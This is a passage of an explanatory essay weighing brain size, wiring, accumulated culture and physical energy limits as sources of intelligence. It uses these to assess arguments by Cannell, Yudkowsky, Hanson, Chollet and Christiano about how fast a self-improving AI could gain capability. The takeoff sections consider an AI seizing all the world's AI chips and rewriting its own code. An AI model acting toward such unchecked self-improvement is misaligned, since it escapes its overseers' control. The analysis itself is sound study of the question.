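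The group took this as support for the idea that cortical neurons are what matter for intelligence. Before the elephant study, though, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the best guide was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. Elephants have about 256 billion by that measure, and humans about 85 billion. The hypothesis fits the elephant result because the group dropped the cerebellum from it. They had a reason, since the extra neurons may serve the trunk or the very low-pitched sounds that elephants use to communicate, but the result would be stronger evidence if they had predicted it.

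There is also evidence that the cerebellum matters for intelligence. In *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage*, Raia and Melchionna (2026) describe a comparison of 51 primate species focusing on Crus I, a part of the cerebellum that works with the prefrontal cortex. The relative size of Crus I accounted for half of the differences between species in general intelligence and about 80 per cent of the differences in self-control. If neurons contribute more in some parts of the brain than in others, the total neuron count is the wrong measure, because it leaves out how the neurons are distributed, which is a matter of configuration.

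Whales posed a more serious problem. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used the slicing method on ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is almost twice the human number by the same method. They concluded that the number of neurons does not explain why people are cleverer than whales.

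Herculano-Houzel's group doubted the figure. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* had described how the cortex grows in even-toed hoofed mammals, the closest land relatives of whales, and those rules implied about 3 billion neurons for a pilot whale. To test the rules on a whale, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved the right half of one minke whale's brain and counted its cortical neurons. Doubled to cover both halves, the count was 3.2 billion, compared with an earlier estimate of 12.8 billion for the species from brain slices.

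| | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the cerebellum | Method and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion | 69 billion | Dissolving, four men |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | 251 billion | Dissolving, one animal |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 54 billion | Dissolving, half of one brain |
| Pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 billion | no count | Slicing, ten animals |

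Herculano-Houzel's group suspects that the slicing studies examined too little tissue. Mortensen's team counted an average of only 198 neurons per animal. But chance alone cannot explain the gap, because a count of 198 has a random error of about 7 per cent, and all ten pilot whales came out between 29 and 46 billion neurons. One of the methods must have a systematic error, at least in whales. The antibody might fail to mark some whale neurons, for example, but for the older minke figure to be right, it would have had to miss about 10 billion, roughly a fifth of all the grey-matter nuclei classed as non-neuronal.

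The new count is therefore hard to dismiss, but it covers half a brain from one species. Pilot whales belong to the dolphin family, and *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* reports that dolphins have more densely packed neurons in the cortex than the deep-diving toothed whales. Dissolving a pilot whale's brain to count its neurons would be a much better test. For now, whales look less like a counterexample than they did in 2014.

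### Differences that a neuron count misses

Even if people have the most cortical neurons, those neurons may also differ from other animals' in ways that matter. *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, of 235 human and 38 mouse neurons. These were pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, from two of its upper layers. Human neurons in this region are much further apart, at about 26,000 per cubic millimetre, compared with 138,000 in the mouse. But their dendrites are longer and branch more densely near the cell body.

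The team then built computer models of a small piece of each cortex, with about 15,000 neurons in the human model and 17,000 in the mouse model. They looked for groups in which every neuron connects to every other and the signals run in one overall direction. Among pyramidal cells, the largest such groups had 13 neurons in the human model and 10 in the mouse model, and the human model had about three times as many groups in total. To find out why, the researchers built a hybrid model by stretching mouse dendrites to human length, spacing the cells as in human cortex and giving them human axons, the fibres that carry outgoing signals. The groups of pyramidal cells still resembled those in the mouse model. The difference therefore came from the shape of the human dendrites, not their length or the spacing of the cells.

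This evidence of different wiring comes from a model, not from measured connections. The researchers assumed that two neurons could connect wherever their branches came within two thousandths of a millimetre of each other, then deleted possible connections at random until both networks were equally dense. They did not test whether the human network learns or computes anything better. Because they compared people with mice, they cannot say whether the difference is unique to people or shared with chimpanzees.

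Some of the difference may also come from the number of synapses, which is another form of scale. The study's figures imply about 46,000 synapses per neuron in human cortex and 19,000 in the mouse, so counting neurons understates the human advantage if we measure scale by synapses.

Chimpanzees are the more useful comparison. Theories about what makes the human brain special usually focus on the prefrontal cortex. Old measurements cited in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* put it at nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in people and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, found that the clearest differences in wiring were outside the prefrontal cortex.

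Researchers used scans of 30 people, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques to trace bundles of nerve fibres by the way water moves along them. They identified the same 18 bundles in all three species. For each point on the human cortex, they worked out how strongly it connected to each bundle, then searched the other species' brains for the point with the most similar pattern. Human wiring was unusual at the points where even the best match was poor.

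Human brains differed most from chimpanzee brains in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and towards the back, with another large difference in the upper part of the frontal lobe. In people, for example, a bundle of nerve fibres called the arcuate fascicle extends into the middle of the temporal lobe, an area involved in language. Another bundle reaches a region that becomes active when people think about what others believe. Part of the prefrontal cortex differed strongly between people and macaques but much less between people and chimpanzees. The researchers infer that the prefrontal changes came first, in the ancestors of apes and people, and the temporal changes came later, in our own line.

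All the chimpanzees were female, and the results depend on how the researchers defined each bundle's path in the software. But if the findings hold up, a human brain is more than a chimpanzee brain with extra neurons. Long-range wiring is part of a brain's built-in architecture, so a change in it is, strictly speaking, a change in the algorithm. The study does not show that the new algorithm is better, or how much of our ability it explains. A brain may need some rewiring just to keep working as it gets larger. The chimpanzees and humans were adults, so experience could have strengthened some of the connections.

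The best candidate for a change in learning itself is the slow development of human synapses. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025) reports that this development takes five to ten years in people, months in macaques and weeks in mice. Two genes found only in humans help to slow it. When researchers suppressed those genes in human neurons transplanted into mouse brains, the neurons matured far too early. After 18 months, their synapse count matched that of neurons in a child aged five to ten. Other researchers made mouse neurons produce the protein from one of the genes, and the mice had more connections in the cortex and learned better.

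That last result is unusual because it links a particular change in configuration to better performance. But a supporter of the scale view can also explain the slow development in terms of scale. A brain that stays adaptable for ten years gets more training than one that settles within months, and on that view the extra training is what improves performance.

### One learning algorithm, more training

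Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that there is one basic recipe for intelligence and that it is not hard to find. The recipe is approximate Bayesian inference, in which a system keeps a model of the world and revises it as evidence arrives, following the rules of probability as closely as its computing power allows. Cannell thinks that evolution found this recipe several times and that AI researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s. In Cannell's view, as long as the network is flexible enough and its training does not go wrong, intelligence is "proportional to the net compute spent on training".

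He explains the human lead over other primates in the same way. A brain three times as large, a childhood three times as long and some adjustments to the design together give humans about ten times as much training compute. He thinks this was enough to make language possible, and that language accounts for the rest of the lead.

Cannell's earlier essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, gives evidence that the cortex runs one general algorithm. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and they process the echoes largely with cortex that would otherwise handle vision.

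A commenter on Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected that nearly everyone's brain handles the same tasks in the same places, that damage to one spot can take away a single ability such as recognising faces, and that many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. Cannell can account for the consistent layout, because if the eyes always connect to the same area, that area will always learn to see. Competence at birth is harder for him to explain, since a newborn has had little time to learn. He allows for a small set of inborn circuits, and the dispute is partly about how small that set is.

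Steven Byrnes also believes that the cortex runs a simple, general algorithm, but he thinks nobody has found it yet. Cannell thinks today's neural networks already use a version of it, so the remaining work is mostly to train bigger ones. Comparing the compute used by brains and neural networks should help settle this. Cannell estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and he judged that models on this scale had much of human intelligence but not all of it.

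Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, over the same 30 years, gives a total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, a range too wide to decide the matter. GPT-4's training and Byrnes's guess of roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP for his undiscovered algorithm both fall inside it, so a thousandfold difference in efficiency could fit within the uncertainty.

Brains and language models also learn from different amounts of data. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a lifetime, while GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. He regards this as a choice about how to use compute, because the same amount can train a huge network on one lifetime of experience or a much smaller one on many. Someone who sides with Byrnes would say that the brain has a better way of learning from little experience. To find out which explanation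 is right, researchers would have to train a brain-sized network on one lifetime of data and see how intelligent it became.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known historical argument for scale in AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He thinks his colleagues kept making the same mistake. They built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. Meanwhile, computing kept getting cheaper, and simpler methods overtook these programs.

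His first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with a combination of search and learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learned what to look for did much better.

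In his essay, Sutton compares algorithms that can use more computation with ones that cannot, and advises researchers to look for the first kind. The essay is often used to argue that hardware matters and algorithms do not, but search and learning, the methods he favors, are algorithms. Even his example from vision keeps some built-in structure, since the networks rely on convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. His history is also a selection of cases, without measurements. It shows that hand-coded knowledge loses to learning as computing gets cheaper, but not how much of the winning methods' progress came from hardware and how much from better ways of learning.

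Sutton expects the winning methods to be the ones that benefit most from extra computing power. A self-improving AI that discovered such a method would therefore miss much of the benefit if its hardware stayed the same.

### Why self-improvement would be slow

Cannell develops this into an argument against a sudden intelligence explosion. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, also from 2023, he writes the intelligence of an AI as a product:

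intelligence = intelligence per operation × operations per dollar × dollars

Replacing money with energy in this product gives a second limit, and the lower of the two limits applies. To become much more intelligent in a few days, an AI would have to enormously increase at least one of these factors. New chips take months or years to arrive, and the AI can't rent a machine thousands of times larger than the biggest supercomputer, because no such machine exists. That leaves intelligence per operation, which better algorithms can increase.

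But an AI that has thought of a better architecture or learning rule still has to train a new model with it. Cannell assumes that each step up in ability takes about ten times as much training compute as the one before. He put the world's stock of high-end AI chips in 2023 at no more than a million, each doing about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If an AI controlled all of them and human-level ability took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the first step beyond that would take about three hours, the next 28 hours, the third 12 days and the fourth nearly four months. If human-level ability took 10²⁶ FLOP, the first step would take 12 days. Cannell thinks the inefficiency of training on so many scattered chips could make each step 10 to 100 times slower.

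The important assumption is the factor of ten. If the AI's new algorithm needed only a tenth as much compute for the same ability, the next step would take no longer than the last. Cannell considers a long series of such discoveries unlikely, because evolution and AI researchers have both searched widely and keep arriving at similar solutions. He compares this to video games, where programmers learned within a few years to use nearly all of each new console's capacity, but even the cleverest could not make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari.

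Several commenters disputed this. One pointed out that game companies mostly try to save programmers' time, so their products may waste a lot of computing power, while hobbyists who compete to make tiny programs can fit remarkable things into 64 kilobytes. Another expected that an AI would rarely need to train a new model from scratch, since it could adjust and combine existing ones. A third expected algorithms alone to provide an improvement of one to three orders of magnitude before hardware became the limit, with about a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months. That is much slower than an explosion lasting days, but still very fast compared with most technologies.

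Another objection is that if brains were already efficient and progress was smooth, as Cannell argues, it seems humans should not have pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell answers that language and culture caused that leap and that it can happen only once. Much of his case therefore depends on whether he is right about culture.

The scale view also allows for AI that surpasses humans. One reader replied to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could simply be a brain the size of a factory. Cannell expects AI to surpass people once it has enough compute, but he disputes that it could do so within days by rewriting its own code.

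### When scale and algorithm multiply

Cannell's formula also suggests that it may be a mistake to ask whether scale or algorithm matters more. The factors multiply, and there is often no unique way to divide the credit for a product. Imagine two machines, one with a hundred times as many chips as the other, and a new training method that works especially well on large machines. The numbers below are effective compute, with the old method on the small machine as 1:

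| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small machine | 1 | 2 |
| Large machine | 100 | 2,000 |

A developer who moves from the old method on the small machine to the new method on the large one gains a factor of 2,000. That gain can be correctly divided between hardware and method in two ways, depending on which she changes first. If she buys the large machine first, the hardware seems to contribute a factor of 100 and the method a factor of 20. If she adopts the new method first, the method seems to contribute only a factor of 2 and the hardware a factor of 1,000.

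AI researchers can test two algorithms at both a small and a large scale. With brains, we have only two of these four combinations, the chimpanzee's and the human's. We can't examine a chimpanzee-sized brain with human wiring, or a human-sized brain with chimpanzee wiring. If human wiring is useful mainly in a large brain, then the difference in intelligence can't be divided into a part due to size and a part due to wiring, and more accurate neuron counts wouldn't change that.

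The speed of AI progress depends on a narrower, answerable question, which is how much a better method helps on the machine an AI already has. An AI that cannot get more chips is limited to one row of the table. In this example, a better method gives it a gain of a factor of 2 on the small machine and 20 on the large one.

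## The case that shared knowledge made the difference

Cannell argues that language and culture opened the gap between people and chimpanzees, and could do so only once. This is one form of the shared-knowledge view, which gives most of the credit to shared knowledge rather than to the size or design of any single brain. Someone born ten thousand years ago had much the same brain as someone born today, but could not read or build a radio. Since then, the stock of knowledge that each generation receives from the last has grown.

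Such a stock of knowledge could start growing suddenly, because a modest improvement in memory or attention could greatly increase what a population knows. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting the inventor, hold the skill before someone copies it wrongly. That average is 10 people if *p* is 90 per cent, 20 if it is 95 and 100 if it is 99. Richard Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland to the same effect in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

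### Toddlers and apes

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for the human advantage in children too young for school. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a person's gaze.

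On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded in about 68 per cent of trials and the orangutans in 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children succeeded in about 74 per cent and the apes in only 33 to 36 per cent. If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both sets of tests. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these let children acquire other skills.

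But most of the apes were much older than the children, and a tie at two and a half is weak evidence of how adults would compare. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues (2012) gave the same tests to baboons and macaques, which did about as well as the apes on most of them. Since these monkeys have much smaller brains, either brain size matters less than the scale view implies, or the tests miss much of what larger brains are good for. In the second case, the children's tie with the chimpanzees might also mean very little.

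### Chollet's brain in a jar

François Chollet, creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, gave the broadest version of the argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and civilisation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it comes prepared for grasping hands and for eyes on a moving head. He writes that children who grow up in the wild never acquire human language. An AI therefore could not raise its intelligence just by tuning its own brain, as a factory could not raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. In his view, no individual can build an AI cleverer than a human being, but a civilisation may manage it over many generations, and he expects future AIs to contribute to that process as people do.

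Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He first disputed Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Chollet had cited it as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads, so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. The rule starts with no information about the coin's bias, yet after a couple of hundred tosses it predicts about as well as somebody who knew the bias all along. The theorem averages over imaginary worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In a world with regularities, some methods are more general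 than others, which is why people could walk on the Moon although nothing in their evolution had prepared them for it.

That answers the theorem but not the point about upbringing. On upbringing, Yudkowsky argues that there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without human company, because human children nearly always had company. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, but nobody infers that the light contains the instructions for seeing. So children's need for a culture does not show how much of their intelligence comes from it.

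His main example is AlphaGo Zero. Human Go players had built up their knowledge through a long record of games and teaching, and no person could have reinvented it alone. The program surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and every game has a clear result, so practice takes little time or effort. In most sciences, a learner has to wait for results from experiments or observations. The example shows that one system can replace a civilisation's knowledge where it can easily generate its own experience, but it doesn't weaken Chollet's argument elsewhere.

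Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. A thousand brains together are therefore not a thousand times as capable as one. The game is good evidence that people pool their thinking badly, but it is not evidence against the importance of accumulated knowledge, because Kasparov had learned from the same recorded games and opening theory as his opponents.

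The two also disagree about how fast a civilisation improves itself. Chollet says that better tools have helped people make better tools for centuries, yet science has advanced only at a linear pace. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees about recent science, but blames bureaucracy for its pace. He thinks that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, their research would go far faster than it does now, even if slow experiments cut the gain to a factor of fifty. The fifty is a guess, but if brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, as Chollet claims, the factor would have to be close to one.

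### Hanson on content and architecture

Robin Hanson had made a narrower and more testable claim nine years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI could quickly outpace the rest of the world. He thinks researchers overrate architecture, by which he means a system's most important and least modular features. The rest of the system is content, the many small parts that people can add one by one. This is close to the distinction between algorithm and learned content, except that Hanson also counts inborn expectations about which patterns to look for as content.

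One of Hanson's cases is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand professionals a working system with hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a few deep insights and a tight loop of self-improvement were enough, his team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argues that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

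Hanson applies the same reasoning to AI. Twenty deep insights about architecture, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so helped it find the next, would multiply its effectiveness by about a million. He thinks this would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world, and he sees no evidence that such a run of insights exists. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

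Hanson's favourite example of a project that put content first was Cyc, in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless. He wrote that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. In his view, a system without the right machinery only records the facts it is given. Hanson answered that computers already do many things no one can train a chimpanzee to do, so the chimpanzee is a poor guide to which abilities should come first.

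Large language models have since proved Hanson and Yudkowsky each partly right. Hanson wrote that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and these models do. But they acquire it by running a general learning algorithm over ordinary text, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky had predicted that developers would seldom import knowledge from another AI and would let each new system learn for itself, but many developers now start from a model that somebody else trained.

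### Gains that come only once

If humans' lead over chimpanzees comes from a single change that made knowledge accumulate, it is poor evidence that further changes to a brain, or to an AI, would bring similar gains. Yudkowsky considers this objection in his 2013 paper, arguing both sides over several rounds. He grants at the start that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. We cannot credit better brains with whatever share of an achievement like nuclear weapons we already attribute to a larger population or to writing.

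Yudkowsky first replies that the causes depend on one another. If chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The objector can accept this and still say that people crossed a threshold. Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely crossed it, and could be only 1 per cent of the way over. Human speech is a slow and lossy way to share knowledge, while AIs might duplicate a thousand Einsteins who could pass complete skills to one another.

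The next objection is that the first 1 per cent may be worth more than the rest. Yudkowsky imagines a hundred million people whose achievements depend on how much of their thinking adds up. The simplest way to put numbers on this is to multiply the number of minds by the share of their work that accumulates, and to let a population that shares nothing achieve only as much as one mind:

| | Nothing accumulates | 1% accumulates | Everything accumulates |
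|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand minds | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A hundred million minds | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

For the larger population, the first 1 per cent of sharing brings a millionfold gain and the remaining 99 per cent only a hundredfold one. A thousand perfect sharers also do far worse than a hundred million people who share poorly. This counts against a small group of AIs outdoing humanity by communicating better, but much less against a very large group doing so. The toy model treats an Einstein and a novice as equal. It also ignores feedback, through which a little more sharing can turn a process that dies out into one that keeps going. Yudkowsky asks why such enormous gains followed the printing press if speech and writing had already captured most of the benefit.

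He considers a second possible threshold, the ability to think in general terms. Chimpanzees cannot represent the number thirty-seven, but people may be able to understand anything that can be understood. If so, there would be no further gain of this kind to make. He finds this argument much weaker than the one from language, because many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra.

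Yudkowsky concludes that hominids probably did cross thresholds of this kind, but that a young species is unlikely to have crossed all the important ones already. People cannot, for instance, expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own source code. He admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but it weakens his argument from the growth of hominid brains, which was meant to measure the returns to better brain design. The more of the human lead he attributes to language, the less he can infer about those returns from the comparison with chimpanzees.

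### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the jump from apes to people was abrupt but denies that AI must repeat it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced well, not ones that could develop science or technology. It could not favour a trait for its future benefits, and it acted on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge on to the next generation. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees far better at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for a long time, and its effects would look explosive once it arrived. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can. If a simple change makes an AI much more useful, somebody should adopt it early, while the AI is still weak, and progress should be smoother. Christiano still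 expects progress to be very fast, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Ngo points out that this argument is right only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture and AI developers reliably find such changes in their own field. He very roughly estimates the probability of the first condition at 50 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. If the two are independent, the argument has about a 15 per cent chance of being right.

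Ngo's doubts about the first point concern why apes lack language. Christiano may be right that selection neglected it, since a speaker needs a listener and listeners risk being deceived. But altruism has spread among animals despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. Culture may instead be of little use to a species until its other abilities are good enough, as the copying formula suggests. In that case, an AI could also improve steadily for years and then gain a great deal at once. On the second point, Ngo recalls that AI researchers themselves dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

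In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky comments on the essay section by section. He agrees that the path should look somewhat different when engineers are aiming for general ability, but he thinks Christiano has explained away the most informative case. Through a fairly small number of genetic changes, natural selection improved brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and those brains could also design nuclear plants. He concludes that there must be small design changes that open up many fields at once, and that AI developers may come across one too.

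This reply establishes that such changes exist, provided that the individual brain was mainly responsible for opening up so many fields. If the small change instead let knowledge accumulate, thousands of years of shared effort opened up those fields, and an AI that made the equivalent change would need either to repeat that effort or to inherit its results.

### What a trained model inherits

Models trained on human writing learn from the knowledge people have accumulated. So whatever part of the gap between apes and people comes from access to that knowledge, these models have already had most of that gain. A better learning algorithm might learn more from the same writing, but it could not repeat the gain from first getting access to it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope gives a related reason not to expect another leap like the human one. Pope argues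 that what most animals learn in a lifetime is lost when they die, so people gained enormously when they began to preserve it. AI training has always preserved what models learn.

AI has an advantage in copying that people never had. Every child starts from nothing and needs many years to catch up with what others know. A trained model is a file that its developer can duplicate exactly, which makes *p* equal to 1 in the copying formula. A skill that one copy has learned can be available to a million copies within hours. But a thousand copies that each learn something different end up with different parameters, and combining what they have learned is harder than duplicating any one of them. Models with different designs cannot exchange parameters at all. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that two AIs that separately learn what an apple is will each store the concept in a form the other cannot read.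 Such models can still teach each other through text and examples, as people do, but much faster.

The shared-knowledge view is therefore a better argument against one AI improving itself in isolation than against rapid progress by many AIs working together. Chollet's claim that no brain improves alone does not apply to a million copies that share their results, and Hanson's scenario already allowed an AI industry to grow very quickly as a whole. The rate of growth would depend on how fast AIs can produce new knowledge, which in many fields requires waiting for experiments.

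## The case that energy and heat set the limit

A developer can easily copy a trained model, but every copy needs electricity to run, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. On the physical view, energy and heat limit how capable a brain or a machine can become. The implications for the speed of AI progress depend on how much energy the brain wastes. If it wastes nearly all of it, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will still be far from the physical limits. If it wastes little, they will have used up most of the possible gains by then, leaving no room for an AI to make a sudden leap in hardware. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell estimates that a millionfold waste would leave room for about two more decades of chip improvement at the usual pace. An intelligence explosion might achieve that improvement much faster.

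### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so there must still be a physical difference between the case where the cell held 0 and the case where it held 1. The cell is now 0 in both cases, so the difference must be in the surroundings, which can now be in twice as many states as before.

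Physicists measure the number of possible states by entropy, and doubling that number adds *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes *T* times as much energy, so erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that is

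1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

or about 0.018 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) Nobody managed to measure so little heat until 2012, when physicists used a laser to hold a tiny bead in a trap with two wells and tracked it as it flipped between them, as Johnston reports in *Wiping data will cost you energy* (2012).

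Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but it doesn't lower the minimum total energy once refrigeration is included. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit can release about a quarter as much heat as at room temperature. But a refrigerator then has to pump that heat out to room temperature, and even an ideal one needs about 2.9 joules of work for every joule it removes. The total is again 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

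The limit applies only to erasing information. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers, keeps the 32-bit sum and discards the originals erases 32 bits. If it kept one of the originals, the sum would determine the other, so no information would be erased and the addition would have no minimum energy.

### Yudkowsky's millionfold margin

Yudkowsky uses the limit to argue that thinking could run about a million times faster than it does in a brain, without smaller, colder or more exotic computers. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. If heat allowed a millionfold speed-up too, a mind could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. His check on the heat takes three divisions:

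- 20 watts, at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, would pay for 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.
- The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each is active about once a second, that leaves 70 million erasures for each synaptic event.
- Speed everything up a million times on the same 20 watts, and 70 erasures remain for each event.

He takes 70 erasures per event to be enough, and so puts the brain about six orders of magnitude above the minimum. The least certain number is how often synapses are active. He found estimates from 0.003 to 10 times a second, which would leave from 7 to about 23,000 erasures per event after the speed-up. In 2021 he repeated the claim, in a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, but said the brain was about half a million times less efficient than the limit. He attributes this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every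 spike.

This arithmetic is sound, but it shows only how much energy the brain has for each synaptic event, not how much a synaptic event needs.

### Cannell's practical limit

Cannell thinks a synaptic event needs a lot of energy, and his first reason is reliability. At the Landauer energy, the textbook minimum, random thermal motion flips a bit almost half the time, which makes the bit useless. The error rate falls steeply as the energy rises. By Cannell's figures, a bit held with 0.1 electronvolts is wrong about one time in a hundred, while at about 1 electronvolt a graphics chip would make about two errors a month. A reliable bit therefore takes about 50 times the Landauer energy.

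Cannell also thinks a synapse does more than switch a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, in analogue form, by letting through more or fewer charged particles. If about *N* particles cross, the number varies randomly by about √*N*, so the relative error is about 1/√*N*. 8-bit precision means telling 256 levels apart, which requires an error below 1/256 and therefore about 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000, which comes to about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication at the low voltage neurons use. He adds that biologists believe a similar number of ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event, which suggests that the synapse does not use many more than it needs.

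Cannell also estimates the energy used by wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy of one reliable bit to pass the signal to the next. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is close to what real chips use. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of axons and dendrites carrying about 10 bits a second, so by the same rule its wiring needs about 1 watt. The synapses need up to another watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) supports his emphasis on wiring, citing analyses in which most of the brain's energy goes on communication between neurons.

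A smaller brain would have shorter wires, but it would also run hotter. Cannell calculates that 10 watts spread over a brain's surface is about as intense as sunlight on the ground, and that without active cooling it would boil the blood. A brain a tenth as wide using the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. Running a brain faster would also heat it. A brain-like machine a million times faster would use a million times the power, or 10 megawatts in the space of a skull, which would make its surface hotter than the sun's. On this account, neurons are slow because that lets a brain keep an enormous memory active on very little power.

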